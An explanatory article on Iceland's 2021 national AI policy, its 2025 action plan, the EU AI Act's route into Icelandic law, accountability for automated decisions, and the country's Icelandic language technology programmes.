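# Iceland's 2021 National Policy on Artificial Intelligence

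## What the policy is and what it commits the government to

*Stefna Íslands um gervigreind* ("Iceland's policy on artificial intelligence") is a 38-page policy that the Prime Minister's Office published in April 2021. A five-member committee wrote it in Icelandic. It is meant to establish a shared ethical foundation for developing and using AI, and its proposals fall under three pillars: AI for everyone's benefit, a competitive economy, and education in step with the times.

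The policy has no legal force of its own, and the committee did not specify who should carry out the proposals, how to fund them or when to finish them. The government named responsible ministries and set deadlines only in July 2025, in its first action plan on AI. By then it also thought the 2021 policy was ready for revision.

### How the policy came about

Iceland's AI policy followed broader government work on the "fourth industrial revolution", a common name for the changes that AI, robotics and connected devices bring to work and production. The government published a report on the subject in 2019 and an action plan in 2020. Iceland had also joined its Nordic and Baltic neighbours in a 2018 declaration on AI. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, that declaration covers joint work on skills, access to data, ethical guidelines and technical standards,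 along with a wish to avoid unnecessary regulation.

Katrín Jakobsdóttir, then prime minister, appointed the committee in October 2020. Its members interviewed a range of people, including OECD staff, and invited public comments in early 2021. The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) sent in 14 pages of advice in March, according to *Iceland Has a New AI Policy*, its announcement of the finished document. On 15 March, the disability association Landssamtökin Þroskahjálp welcomed the work in its *Umsögn Landssamtakanna Þroskahjálpar um stefnu um gervigreind* (2021) and warned that systems which find patterns in data can carry statistical bias into decisions about people. The committee delivered its text in April, so it had only weeks to consider these submissions.

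### What the committee meant by AI

The committee defined human intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills, and AI as the same ability in a computer system. The ministry then in charge of innovation used this definition again three and a half years later in a study of AI's economic prospects, Háskóla-, iðnaðar- og nýsköpunarráðuneytið's *Efnahagsleg tækifæri gervigreindar á Íslandi* (2024). The study also describes AI more loosely as a way of getting machines to do human work.

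The committee's definition lasted partly because it names no technique. The disability association had listed machine learning, image analysis, neural networks, robotics and several other fields, and a list like that needs updating. But the committee's definition leaves unclear whether a simple statistical model in a spreadsheet "acquires knowledge", or whether a program that follows hand-written rules counts as AI. This hardly matters in a statement of values, but a law that imposes duties on the makers of AI systems needs a more precise definition.

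The committee also assumed that AI is narrow, meaning that each system does one task. That no longer holds for much of the AI that people now use, because a single general-purpose model can write, translate, program and interpret images. The assumption still fits tools built for one purpose, such as a model recorded by the OECD in 2023 that predicts which Icelandic tax returns leave out rental income.

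### The aim and the three pillars

The English summary of *Iceland's AI Action Plan 2025-2027* (Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education, 2025) restates the 2021 policy's aim of a strong, common ethical foundation based on sound knowledge of AI. The Icelandic version adds knowledge of the technology's security challenges. So the committee tied ethics to competence from the start. On this view, a society that does not understand AI cannot hold a considered ethical position on it, which helps explain why education has its own pillar.

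Under the first pillar, AI for everyone's benefit, people who develop or adopt AI should keep in mind values on which Icelanders broadly agree, such as democracy, freedom and equality. The second pillar concerns Icelandic businesses' ability to compete by using AI. Under the third, schools and universities are to prepare people for continued digital change.

The committee treated the Icelandic language and digital public services as work already under way that its policy depended on to succeed, not as pillars, though summaries often list them as pillars. The language work was a state-funded programme to build software such as speech recognition and machine translation for Icelandic. The mistake is understandable, since public services did become a pillar in 2025 and both subjects now dominate the headlines, as in All Things Nordic's *Iceland’s AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at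 the Centre* (2026). Language is still not a pillar, but one of five actions under "AI for everyone's benefit" in the 2025 action plan.

The state first planned its language technology programme for 2018 to 2022, well before the committee met, so what that programme built is poor evidence that the policy worked.

The committee wrote the policy for the next one to three years. That period had ended by the spring of 2024, more than a year before the government published a plan to carry the policy out.

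### What kind of document it is

The 2021 policy is not a law, and it is uncertain whether Iceland's parliament, Alþingi, ever considered it. A government that wants to put a policy on a firmer footing can ask Alþingi to pass a law or adopt a parliamentary resolution, which states parliament's will without creating legal duties for citizens. IIIM reported at the time that the prime minister planned to present the policy to Alþingi later that month, but no record of a presentation or debate has been found, and the ministry's account of the policy in the 2025 action plan mentions neither. It is safest to assume that the policy rests on the authority of the government that published it, so later governments are free to follow it or let it lapse.

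Even a government willing to follow the policy would have to do little, and IIIM's description of the contents as "policy suggestions" is about right. The committee wrote that its ideas still needed work on execution, funding and measures of success. A typical proposal begins "it should be considered whether" and then describes a step the state might take, so ministers can comply by considering the step and deciding against it. The proposals also name no responsible ministry, budget or deadline.

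This is defensible, since five people with about six months could hardly allocate money or give orders to ministries, and it may make sense to settle a shared ethical foundation before arguing over budgets. The government had also worked in two stages before, with the report on the fourth industrial revolution in 2019 and the action plan a year later. But the second stage took much longer this time. A draft action plan on AI appeared in November 2024 and the final version in July 2025, four years and three months after the policy.

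Binding rules on AI reach Iceland through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, independently of the 2021 policy. Iceland is outside the European Union, but under this agreement it takes on most of the law of the EU's single market. An EU act does not apply in Iceland automatically. The parties first add it to the agreement, and Iceland then brings it into national law. In July 2025 the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to risk and bans some uses, was going through the first of these steps. Once both are complete, Icelandic companies and public bodies will have enforceable duties concerning AI.

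### The 2025 action plan

The full text of the plan, *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind 2025-2027* (Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education, 2025), supplies much of what the committee had left out. Each of its 20 actions has a page that gives its aim, a description of the work, the expected output, the deadline, the responsible ministry and the body that will carry it out.

The fourth action, for example, aims to reduce the risk of bias and discrimination when public bodies use AI in their decisions. Its output is an overview of how AI affects equality, with proposals for improvement, due by spring 2026. The culture ministry is responsible for the action, and Jafnréttisstofa, the state's equality agency, carries it out. The action is also part of a proposed resolution on gender equality that came before Alþingi, Iceland's parliament, in March 2025.

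The ministry kept the three pillars of 2021 and added two that reflect the priorities of the government then in office.

| Pillar | Origin | Actions | Example of an output, with its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for everyone's benefit | 2021 policy | 5 | A bill for a law on AI, spring 2026 |
| A competitive economy | 2021 policy | 6 | A national data policy, spring 2026 |
| Education in step with the times | 2021 policy | 3 | Rules and guidance on AI in schools, spring 2027 |
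| New approaches in public services | Added | 4 | A policy on the use of AI in the ministries, autumn 2026 |
| The health system of the future | Added | 2 | A report on obstacles to AI in health care, spring 2026 |

The two new pillars date from the draft, Háskóla-, iðnaðar- og nýsköpunarráðuneytið's *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind* (2024). When the draft came out, Iceland Monitor's *Iceland could be a leader in the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024) described three pillars from 2021 and two new ones. The draft had 25 actions and the plan the government adopted has 20, but the higher number still circulates, for instance in BABL AI's *Iceland Unveils Ambitious AI Action Plan for 2024–2026*.

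This commitment is much firmer on responsibility and timing, but not on funding. The culture ministry alone is responsible for 11 of the 20 actions, and at least ten of the 20 were due by spring 2026. The standard page for an action has a line for its link to the United Nations' development goals but none for its cost, so the funding gap that the committee admitted in 2021 remained four years later.

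Most of the promised outputs are also documents, such as analyses, guidelines, policies and agreements. Respondents to the consultation on the plan had asked for investment in computing power and data storage, but the plan mainly offers a survey of existing capacity and a forecast of future need. A few actions should produce something that people can use, including a national centre for AI and language technology, a store of fisheries data and a shared application system for public grant funds. The fisheries store and the grant system are due in autumn 2027, although the plan is valid for only two years from July 2025. On the Icelandic language, the government promises to pay particular attention to the interests of Icelandic in future investment and policy, a commitment that is hardly easier to check than the 2021 wording.

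The bill for an AI law was due in spring 2026. On 27 September 2026, Þorláksson (2026) reported in *Boðar fyrstu lögin og reglurnar gagnvart gervigreind* that the minister was announcing new AI legislation for the coming winter, which suggests that the work had slipped by at least half a year. Delays to the proposals in the 2021 policy could not be identified this way, because those proposals had no deadlines.

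### The planned revision

The ministry wrote in the action plan that AI had developed so fast that it was time to revise the 2021 policy as well. The revision would run alongside the plan's actions and draw on their results. The ministry also planned to consider whether AI and language technology should continue to have separate policies or share one. That question is somewhat urgent because the current language technology plan expires at the end of 2026. The ministry scheduled a review of the action plan every six months and a full review by mid-2027, but gave no date for revising the policy.

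Work similar to the revision that the action plan promised has begun, though it is unclear whether ministers regard it as that revision. Davíðsdóttir (2026), in *Starfshópur um gervigreind tekinn til starfa*, reported on 9 July 2026 that a working group on the government's approach to AI, proposed by the prime minister and the culture minister, had started work. Three months later a government-appointed expert group, which may be the same one, put forward 69 proposals, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026). These are not yet government policy, but they could well become the basis of a new AI policy. As of early December 2026, no successor to the 2021 text is known to have appeared.

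No one seems to have assessed the old policy before replacing it. The OECD keeps an online database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and its entry for the Icelandic policy, *Stefna slands um gervigreind* (the database drops the first letter of "Íslands"), lists "No" under evaluation. This is weak evidence on its own, because the entry may be out of date. Its web address still contains the word "forthcoming" more than five years after publication. An evaluator would also first have had to define measures of success, which the committee had left for later.

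## Ethics, responsibility and law

The first pillar, AI for everyone's benefit, contains most of the policy's ethics. Values such as democracy, freedom and equality give a programmer or a caseworker little practical help, so the committee proposed that Iceland adopt a set of European guidelines. It also argued that firms can take responsibility for their AI systems' decisions. It proposed an advisory council and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new technology under supervision. The committee looked to the European Union for binding rules and expected an EU law in 2021.

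### The trustworthy AI guidelines

An expert group that the European Commission had appointed published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. In the group's view, AI deserves trust if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Robust AI works reliably and does not cause unintended harm, even when its makers mean well. The group left the law to others and set out seven requirements for the ethical and robust parts:

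- Human agency and oversight: people can understand, question and override the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably, withstands attacks and fails safely.
- Privacy and data governance: its operators protect personal data and check the quality of all data.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI, and experts can trace and explain its results.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: everyone can use the system, and it does not disadvantage particular groups.
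- Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, democracy and nature.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system, auditors can examine it and people it harms can get redress.

The committee proposed that Iceland adopt these guidelines and adapt them to local conditions, as it said Norway and Czechia had done. This made sense for a small country because Icelandic developers who hoped to sell abroad would work to the same standard as European competitors, and the committee would not have to write its own ethical code.

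Applying the requirements together is harder, because they can conflict and the expert group did not rank them. For instance, a developer needs to know who is disabled to check whether a system treats disabled people unfairly, but privacy rules protect that kind of information. Landssamtökin Þroskahjálp, the disability association, wrote in 2021 that data can expose discrimination, but also that details of disability and illness in published court rulings can harm people's chances of finding work or housing. The conflict is greater in Iceland, which has roughly 400,000 people, because the members of a small group may be too few for a reliable test and easy to identify. Advice on choosing between conflicting requirements would probably be the most useful thing an Icelandic version could add.

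### Who is responsible when an AI system decides

Accountability is difficult to apply when no person made the decision in question. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and the committee tried to close it with an argument in three steps:

1. It is hard to blame a firm for a decision that was nobody's own.
2. Nobody can blame the AI system either.
3. The firm can still take responsibility, and it does so by choosing to operate in the field.

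If the argument is sound, someone is accountable for the system even when no one is at fault. The committee cited the philosophers Gary Watson and David Enoch, whose work helps explain how this could be. Watson distinguishes attributing an action to someone, because it expresses that person's aims and values, from holding someone accountable for it, by demanding an answer or imposing a penalty. A firm may therefore be accountable for an automated decision that expresses nobody's aims. Enoch argues that people can take responsibility for things at the edge of their own agency, much as parents do for what their children do.

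But someone at the firm chose the system, approved the data and decided how many mistakes to tolerate. If managers know that a system wrongly rejects two in every hundred applicants and introduce it anyway, they have decided to accept those rejections and can easily be blamed for them, even though they did not choose which applicants to reject. The committee's premise that the decision was nobody's own holds only in a narrower set of cases, such as errors that no reasonable test would have revealed. It may also hold where a supplier, a buyer and an operator each made a small, defensible choice and the combination caused harm.

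If companies take responsibility voluntarily, they can also decline it. A company could sell a recruitment tool under a contract that makes the customer responsible for the results. The committee could reply that a company takes responsibility by entering the field, whatever the contract says. But then the company's choice matters much less than the rule that anyone who enters the field must answer for the consequences, and someone has to make and enforce that rule.

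Enoch has a better reply: people sometimes have a moral duty to take responsibility, and do wrong if they refuse. This is plausible for a firm that profits from a system. Still, a moral duty is of limited use to someone who has lost a job or a home unless a court or an authority can enforce it. Landssamtökin Þroskahjálp, citing the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 statement on machine learning by Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now, wrote that companies must respect human rights always and everywhere. This is a firmer starting point because the duty does not depend on a company's consent. The committee's argument therefore works best as a reason to pass a law like the one on defective products, which already makes manufacturers pay for harm without proof of fault.

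### An AI system refuses someone a benefit

The argument also applies poorly to public bodies. A firm can stay out of AI, and its customers can often go elsewhere, but a benefits agency has to handle every application and has no competitors. The committee's own example was an AI system that refuses someone a benefit, which raises the questions of what rights the person has, whether the agency can show that the system is right, and who supervises it.

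The data protection act (No. 90/2018), which brought the EU's General Data Protection Regulation into Icelandic law, already covers much of the question about rights. As a rule, nobody has to accept a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. A public agency can make such decisions if a law permits it and includes safeguards for the person affected. That person can also see the data the agency holds about them, demand corrections and get meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

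These rights are weaker when a caseworker signs the refusal, because the computer has not then made the decision alone. The caseworker may still defer to the computer, however. Landssamtökin Þroskahjálp described American systems that estimate the risk of child abuse and neglect, and wrote that professionals who use them become more likely to doubt their own judgement. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that an automated score can itself count as a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

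The Administrative Procedures Act (No. 37/1993) also lets applicants ask for the reasons behind a refusal and generally lets them appeal. In September 2025 the government's list of planned legislation, *Þingmálaskrá 157. löggjafarþings 2025–2026* (Ríkisstjórn Íslands, 2025), included a bill that would let independent appeals committees ask the EFTA Court for advisory opinions on how to interpret EEA law, as Icelandic courts already can. This could help an applicant whose case depended on European rules about AI.

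Existing law does less to ensure that the system's decisions are correct. Under the data protection act, the agency must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully and keeps the data accurate, and it must assess serious risks to people's rights in advance. But a system can work from accurate data and still apply the benefit rules wrongly. The agency's duty to give reasons offers some protection, because the agency would struggle to justify a refusal with a statistical score alone. The score may show that most similar applicants failed to qualify, but this is not a reason why this applicant does not qualify.

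The Data Protection Authority supervises the use of personal data, an appeals committee can review the refusal, and the parliamentary ombudsman can examine the agency's conduct. None of them is responsible for routinely testing the system across all its decisions. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people challenge, so errors could go unnoticed for years if they mainly affect people who rarely appeal.

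The EU AI Act treats as high-risk any system that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The maker of such a system must test and document it and design it for human oversight. The agency using it must assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants that it is using AI, and a person who is refused can ask what part the system played. Each country names authorities to supervise compliance.

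Appeals were still a concern when the government later consulted on its AI action plan. Respondents asked for accessible ways to challenge decisions, according to the government's summary of the responses, Samráðsgátt stjórnvalda's *Niðurstöður samráðs í málinu Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind* (2025). The government's reply covered transparency, data quality and bias, but not appeals.

### Where AI may be used at all

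In the benefit example, the agency has already chosen to use AI. In its response to the committee, the Data Protection Authority wanted the state to decide first where AI may be used, and gave face recognition by the police as an example.

The example is well chosen, because individual rights offer little protection against face recognition. Someone who walks past a camera may never learn that the police have identified them, whereas a refused applicant knows about the refusal and can complain. Landssamtökin Þroskahjálp described a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare photographs of 535 members of Congress with 25,000 photographs of people who had been arrested. The software produced 28 false matches, and its errors varied with skin colour. Face recognition has improved since then, but greater accuracy also makes it easier to track people,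 so it cannot settle whether the police should have the technology.

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and restricts others. This is more workable than having the state approve every use in advance, which would be slow, and almost impossible for general-purpose models that people put to new uses every day. Under the Act, police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and only if national law allows it. A government that wants the technology therefore has to pass a law, much as the Data Protection Authority wanted. It is uncertain how far this will apply in Iceland, because the EEA agreement covers the single market and not police cooperation.

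Landssamtökin Þroskahjálp was more concerned with who takes part in such decisions. It argued that human rights organisations will never foresee all the problems AI creates, and that AI specialists are not experts in human rights law. It therefore asked for a forum where rights groups, public bodies and people who work with AI could identify risks together. It also wanted the state to write its human rights obligations into laws, regulations and the AI policy itself.

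The association had tried to do some of this work alone. It asked large recruitment agencies whether they used AI to sift job applications, and concluded that the state needed to collect such information systematically. It also pointed to a Dutch court ruling that a system for detecting benefit fraud had subjected poor and chronically ill people to excessive surveillance and violated their privacy. A rights lawyer might have spotted that problem early, but would have needed a technical expert to explain what the system did with the data.

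The government partly met the request in 2025. In the action plan, the culture ministry (Menningar-, nýsköpunar- og háskólaráðuneytið) named Þroskahjálp as one of the partners in a study of how AI affects different groups, including children, immigrants and disabled people. The study, due in spring 2026, was meant to list measures to protect people disadvantaged by rapid technological change. This gives the association a say in one study, which is much less than a permanent forum. Neither Þroskahjálp nor the Data Protection Authority was among the 12 respondents to the consultation on the plan listed on Samráðsgátt stjórnvalda, the government's consultation portal. The government had not invited respondents individually.

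### The guidelines, the council and the sandboxes since 2021

None of the 20 actions in the 2025 plan adopts the trustworthy AI guidelines. In the plan's introduction, the Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education cited recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO. The planned centre for AI and language technology is to write its own guidelines on responsible adoption, and a separate action covers guidance for public bodies. Iceland seems to have chosen to write new guidelines, although the committee wanted to use existing ones. The seven requirements in the trustworthy AI guidelines could still reach Iceland through the AI Act, since the EU drew on them when writing it.

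The ministry also uses the word "responsible" differently from the committee, which had asked who is accountable for harm. The ministry defined responsible AI as a deliberate effort to make the technology's use and effects consistent with ethical values and fundamental rights. An organisation can make that effort and still cause harm, and the definition does not establish who would then be accountable.

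The first action in the draft plan of November 2024, called "Vettvangur fyrir gervigreind" ("AI forum"), was a possible successor to the advisory council. Þroskahjálp had used the same Icelandic word, *vettvangur*, for a place where people would work together, but the forum in the draft was a website. Háskóla-, iðnaðar- og nýsköpunarráðuneytið, the ministry that wrote the draft, planned to have an outside contractor run the site. It would carry news of courses, research and events, examples of successful projects, and guidance on the coming legislation. The ministry also described a fictional user, a visually impaired specialist named Jón who browses the site with a screen reader.

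The final list of actions omits the website and does not set up an advisory council. Of the listed actions, the centre for AI and language technology comes closest to a council, since the state, universities, local authorities, employers and unions are to support it jointly. But its main tasks are training, research and practical use, so it would promote AI while advising on its risks. The working group and the expert group of 2026 look more like the council the committee had in mind, although such groups are usually temporary.

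Neither the draft nor the final plan has a separate action on regulatory sandboxes. The idea is attractive for a small country because a firm gets legal advice before it has spent much money and the supervisor learns how the technology works. But a small authority would have to find staff for the work, and might later have to investigate a firm it had helped. Sandboxes may return through European law, since the AI Act requires every EU member state to set one up, alone or with other countries.

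### From an expected EU law to an Icelandic bill

The committee was right to expect the EU to act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the same month the committee delivered its policy, but the EU did not adopt the Act until 2024. Iceland could hardly have prepared a detailed bill before then without guessing what the final Act would say.

In the draft action plan of November 2024, the ministry of universities, industry and innovation (Háskóla-, iðnaðar- og nýsköpunarráðuneytið) promised only to look after Iceland's interests as the act entered the EEA agreement and to analyse the legal framework. It stressed that legislation must not hold back innovation or the rapid adoption of AI. In the final plan of July 2025, the government went further and promised a bill, due in spring 2026. According to the English summary from the Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher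 Education, the new government had made a clear legal framework part of its programme to protect fundamental rights and build public trust.

Before it could write the bill, the Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education had to work out what adaptations Iceland needed, what the act would cost and which institutions would enforce it. It also wanted the regulatory burden to be no heavier than necessary. In the benefit example, the choice of institutions determines who would check the agency's system.

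It is unclear whether the AI Act is now part of the EEA Agreement, and nothing firm is known about its progress since July 2025. Adding it requires a decision by a joint committee of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, as the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* explains.

A long delay in incorporating the AI Act would not be unusual. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 595 EU acts awaiting incorporation on 8 April 2026. It had incorporated 388 in the six months to mid-May, and at that rate the 595 would take about nine months. The AI Act had already waited a year by July 2025, and it could easily take longer than most acts because it raises questions about costs, supervisors and police powers.

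It is also unclear whether a bill is before Alþingi. In September 2026 the culture minister announced legislation for the coming winter, and Þorláksson described it as the first of its kind in Iceland. The minister added that it would be best if the international community agreed on a common legal framework. Iceland has already signed one attempt at such a framework, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, but signing alone does not bind it to the convention.

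Icelandic companies that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the AI Act in any case, because it covers foreign suppliers to the EU market. In Iceland, a person refused a benefit by an AI system still has to rely on the data protection act and ordinary administrative law.

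## The Icelandic language and the language technology programme

The committee considered AI that works in Icelandic necessary for its other aims. For instance, a right to an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot read it. The committee relied on the existing five-year language technology programme instead of proposing language measures itself, and described a decision on what should follow that programme as a foundation of its aims.

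The government did make that decision. The programme ended in 2023, and a plan for 2024 to 2026, Menningar- og viðskiptaráðuneytið's *Íslenskan okkar, alls staðar* (2024) ("Our Icelandic, everywhere"), came out the following March. The committee deserves only part of the credit, because a follow-up had already been requested in the 2020 action plan on the fourth industrial revolution.

### Why language matters to AI

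The committee gave three reasons: Icelandic must be usable in new technology to have equal standing with other languages, people who speak no foreign language well would otherwise fall behind, and prejudices in Icelandic data can differ from those in English data.

The market alone is unlikely to support Icelandic as well as it supports other languages. Software companies seldom support Icelandic because only about 350,000 people speak it as their mother tongue, according to Nikulásdóttir, Guðnason and colleagues in *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023* (2020). Icelandic companies can also save money by working in English, even if they would all prefer Icelandic to remain a working language. *Íslenska aðferðin* (2024), by the culture and business ministry (Menningar- og viðskiptaráðuneytið), compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by letting the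 other down, but both end up worse off if they both do so. Public funding can change companies' choices by making Icelandic as cheap to use as English.

Most Icelanders speak good English, so the worry about people falling behind concerns a smaller group, including young children, some older people and some immigrants. The ministry put the share of residents with another mother tongue at 18%. Language technology can help these residents by translating services that exist only in Icelandic.

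Translation also shows how prejudices can differ between languages. The English sentence "I am strong" does not reveal the speaker's gender, but in Icelandic a man says *ég er sterkur* and a woman *ég er sterk*, so a translation program has to choose. If it uses the masculine form for "strong" and the feminine for "beautiful", it adds a stereotype that was not in the English, and a developer who checks only English text will not see it. A foreign company's model that writes fluent Icelandic can still have this problem, although it largely addresses the committee's other two concerns.

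### Why a small language is technically hard

A computer program learns a language mainly from examples, and Icelandic has few texts and many word forms. A noun has four cases and two numbers, and the definite article is usually an ending on the noun. That makes 16 slots, as with *hestur* ("horse"):

| Case | Singular | Singular with article | Plural | Plural with article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | hestur | hesturinn | hestar | hestarnir |
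| Accusative | hest | hestinn | hesta | hestana |
| Dative | hesti | hestinum | hestum | hestunum |
| Genitive | hests | hestsins | hesta | hestanna |

Suppose a collection of texts mentions horses 48 times. In English, that gives a program an average of 24 examples each of "horse" and "horses". In Icelandic, it gives an average of three examples for each of the noun's 16 combinations of case, number and definiteness, and in practice some forms would be common and others might never appear. The program also has to learn when to use each form. "About a horse" is *um hest*, but "from a horse" is *frá hesti* and "to a horse" is *til hests*.

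Nikulásdóttir and colleagues expected machine translation to need a lot of training data, partly because Icelandic word order is fairly free. The main collection of matching English and Icelandic sentences had only 3.5 million pairs, many of them from film subtitles and documents about medicines.

The researchers planned several ways to work around the shortage. One was to record word forms directly. A database already listed the inflections of about 287,000 words, so a program could recognise *hestanna* even if that form appeared in none of its texts. The researchers also planned to match Icelandic translations of EEA legislation with the English versions, of which there were around 7,000 in 2017.

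Another method, back-translation, makes sentence pairs out of ordinary Icelandic text. An existing program translates the text into English, and developers use the pairs to train a new program to translate from English into Icelandic. The English may be clumsy, but the new program learns to produce Icelandic from text that people wrote.

### The first programme

In 2012, a European comparison of language technology placed Icelandic among the four languages with the lowest score in every area it covered. Alþingi responded in 2014 with a unanimous resolution calling for a long-term plan. Three experts delivered a detailed plan in June 2017. The government's press handout, *Máltækni fyrir íslensku*, listed four priorities: speech recognition, speech synthesis, machine translation, and spelling and grammar checking. The researchers later counted the shared language data as a fifth core project.

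The programme was planned for 2018 to 2022, but work began only on 1 October 2019, so it is also dated 2019 to 2023. Almannarómur, a foundation set up in 2014 to support Icelandic language technology, managed it for the ministry. The SÍM consortium did the research and development. Its nine members were two universities, the Árni Magnússon Institute for Icelandic Studies, the broadcaster RÚV, the credit information company Creditinfo, the association of the visually impaired, and the language technology companies Grammatek, Miðeind and Tiro. Three foreign experts reviewed SÍM's reports before Almannarómur paid for the work.

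| Core project | What the consortium planned |
|---|---|
| Language resources | Yearly editions of the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, a text collection that began with 1.3 billion words |
| Speech recognition | Recordings from all regions and age groups, including children and people learning Icelandic |
| Speech synthesis | Eight voices for one method of producing speech and forty for another |
| Machine translation | Open systems between Icelandic and English, good enough to help translators in particular fields |
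| Spelling and grammar checking | An open checker, and collections of errors by general writers, learners and people with dyslexia |

Nikulásdóttir and colleagues estimated the cost at about €14 million, plus €3.6 million from industry. According to Menningar- og viðskiptaráðuneytið, the state spent about 1,713 million krónur directly between 2018 and 2022, and another 542 million through a competitive research fund. The total is roughly €16 million at the exchange rates of the time. Estonia, a country with similar problems, had spent about €9 million on its first two programmes between 2006 and 2017.

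SÍM's *Máltækniáætlun fyrir íslensku* (2021) lists many results the consortium had produced by October 2021, including the text collection, a pronunciation dictionary, tools for analysing grammar, language models and an open translation system. Members of the public also recorded thousands of hours of speech in a campaign whose patron was the president of Iceland.

The consortium released these results under open licences such as CC BY, Apache and MIT, so almost anyone can use them, including for profit. Books were more difficult because authors feared losing sales and having their style imitated. The Writers' Union of Iceland accepted a compromise in which the consortium cut manuscripts into pieces of about 500 words and shuffled them, and could also remove the authors' names. A model can then learn from literary Icelandic without seeing a whole book that it could reproduce.

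The programme did much less to bring these tools into everyday products. The 2017 plan included a fund to share the cost of this work with companies, but the ministry admitted in *Íslenskan okkar, alls staðar* that the fund was never created. Nearly all grants from the competitive research fund went to projects involving the same research community, and consumer businesses hardly took part.

Six months later, in *Íslenska aðferðin*, the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs wrote that such a fund had existed and had refunded half of companies' development costs. The earlier account is more convincing because it traces where the money went and includes an admission of failure, while the later one was meant to present Iceland's approach as a model for other countries. The failure was avoidable, since Nikulásdóttir and colleagues had already described the same weakness in Estonia, where researchers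 often stopped at prototypes and had few links with business.

### The plan for 2024 to 2026

The culture minister appointed a three-person steering group in May 2023 to prepare the next plan. It consulted companies, universities, public bodies and user groups, and made wider use of the existing tools its main aim. Its seven proposals, as set out by Menningar- og viðskiptaráðuneytið, were:

- a study of whether to create a joint institution for AI and language technology
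- 60 million krónur a year in grants for putting language technology to use
- more promotion and advice, in Iceland and among foreign technology companies
- at least 100 million krónur a year for core projects, which the managers would reassess annually
- 40 million krónur a year for maintaining existing tools and data
- a leading role for the government in adopting the technology
- a review of Iceland's part in CLARIN, a European network for sharing language data.

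The group also wanted at least 85 million krónur a year for running the plan, which Almannarómur would continue to do. Together these sums come to 285 million krónur a year, or about €1.9 million. The earlier programme received an average of 343 million a year directly from the ministry, so the new plan was about a sixth smaller even before inflation. Spending less is reasonable if much of the basic work is complete, but the new plan also had to pay for the grants, which the earlier programme never provided.

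The yearly reassessment corrects a weakness of the first programme, in which the state set the tasks about four years ahead and large language models then became far more important than the planners had expected. In 2023, the people the group consulted still disagreed about what these models meant for Icelandic. Some doubted that Iceland should keep building its own tools from scratch when adapting foreign technology could bring better results for less money.

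### Icelandic in OpenAI's models

By then, Iceland had begun to influence foreign technology directly. In May 2022, the president and the culture minister led a delegation to the United States to show large technology companies the country's data and tools. The most productive meeting led to a collaboration between Miðeind and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Miðeind first helped to train GPT-4 on Icelandic examples of instructions and good answers. This was part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements to improve a model's answers. OpenAI also received more than four billion words of high-quality Icelandic text and a set of tests. According to Menningar- og viðskiptaráðuneytið, OpenAI used the text in GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, and in every later version up to September 2024. The ministry reported improvements in grammar and, above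 all, in understanding Icelandic and translating it into English.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the Icelandic data. New models were improving in many languages at the same time, and the ministry wrote its account with Almannarómur and Miðeind, which both had an interest in the project's success. A fair test would compare versions of the same model trained with and without the extra text.

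Good tests of Icelandic are also difficult to make. A cheap method is to machine-translate an existing English test and have people correct the errors. This can measure whether a model understands a question in Icelandic, but a model that chooses the right answer may still use the wrong grammatical case when writing a letter. Translated questions also test little knowledge of Icelandic history or society. Comprehension, writing and local knowledge therefore need separate scores.

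The ministry's account ends in September 2024, so it probably understates what current models can do. Companies now trust AI with work that people used to do. In September 2026, Kristmannsson reported in *Gervigreindin alls staðar* (2026) that the telecoms company Síminn planned to use AI to translate its foreign programmes. He also complained that the education minister spoke of translating foreign teaching materials as if it cost nothing.

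### The 2025 action plan and the joint centre

The third action in the 2025 action plan concerns Icelandic. The Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education promised continued public investment, particularly in large Icelandic language models trained on data that reflect the country's language and culture. It also wanted the state to put the interests of Icelandic first when making laws and rules on AI. The action is due in autumn 2026, but it does not require anyone to deliver a model, collect a set amount of text or reach a test score.

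The sixth action, a joint centre for AI and language technology due in spring 2026, is more concrete. The idea came partly from the 2021 policy. The committee saw a gap between research and practical use, noted that most neighbouring countries had AI institutions, and wanted the government to consider how Iceland should respond. The 2024 steering group added language technology and studied two Nordic examples. The state, EU grants and business each provide about a third of the funding for Denmark's Alexandra Institute. AI Sweden gets half its funding from the state innovation agency and half from about 120 companies and universities.

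The government then asked Almannarómur to study whether such a centre was feasible, and Almannarómur recommended creating one. It was well placed to judge the need but hardly neutral, because it was also an obvious candidate to run the centre.

It is uncertain whether the joint centre has opened. A centre with similar tasks won European funding in October 2025, according to Reykjavik University's *ISK 1.4 Billion Allocated for Iceland to Establish National AI and Supercomputing* (2025). EuroHPC, the EU's partnership for supercomputing, awarded about half of the 1.4 billion krónur to a group led by Almannarómur. The University of Iceland, one of the partners, described a service that offers computing power, software, data and advice to people developing AI. This overlaps with the planned work of the joint centre, which is also meant to organise training and write guidelines on responsible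 use. The grant may instead belong to another action in the 2025 plan, on cooperation with a European "AI factory".

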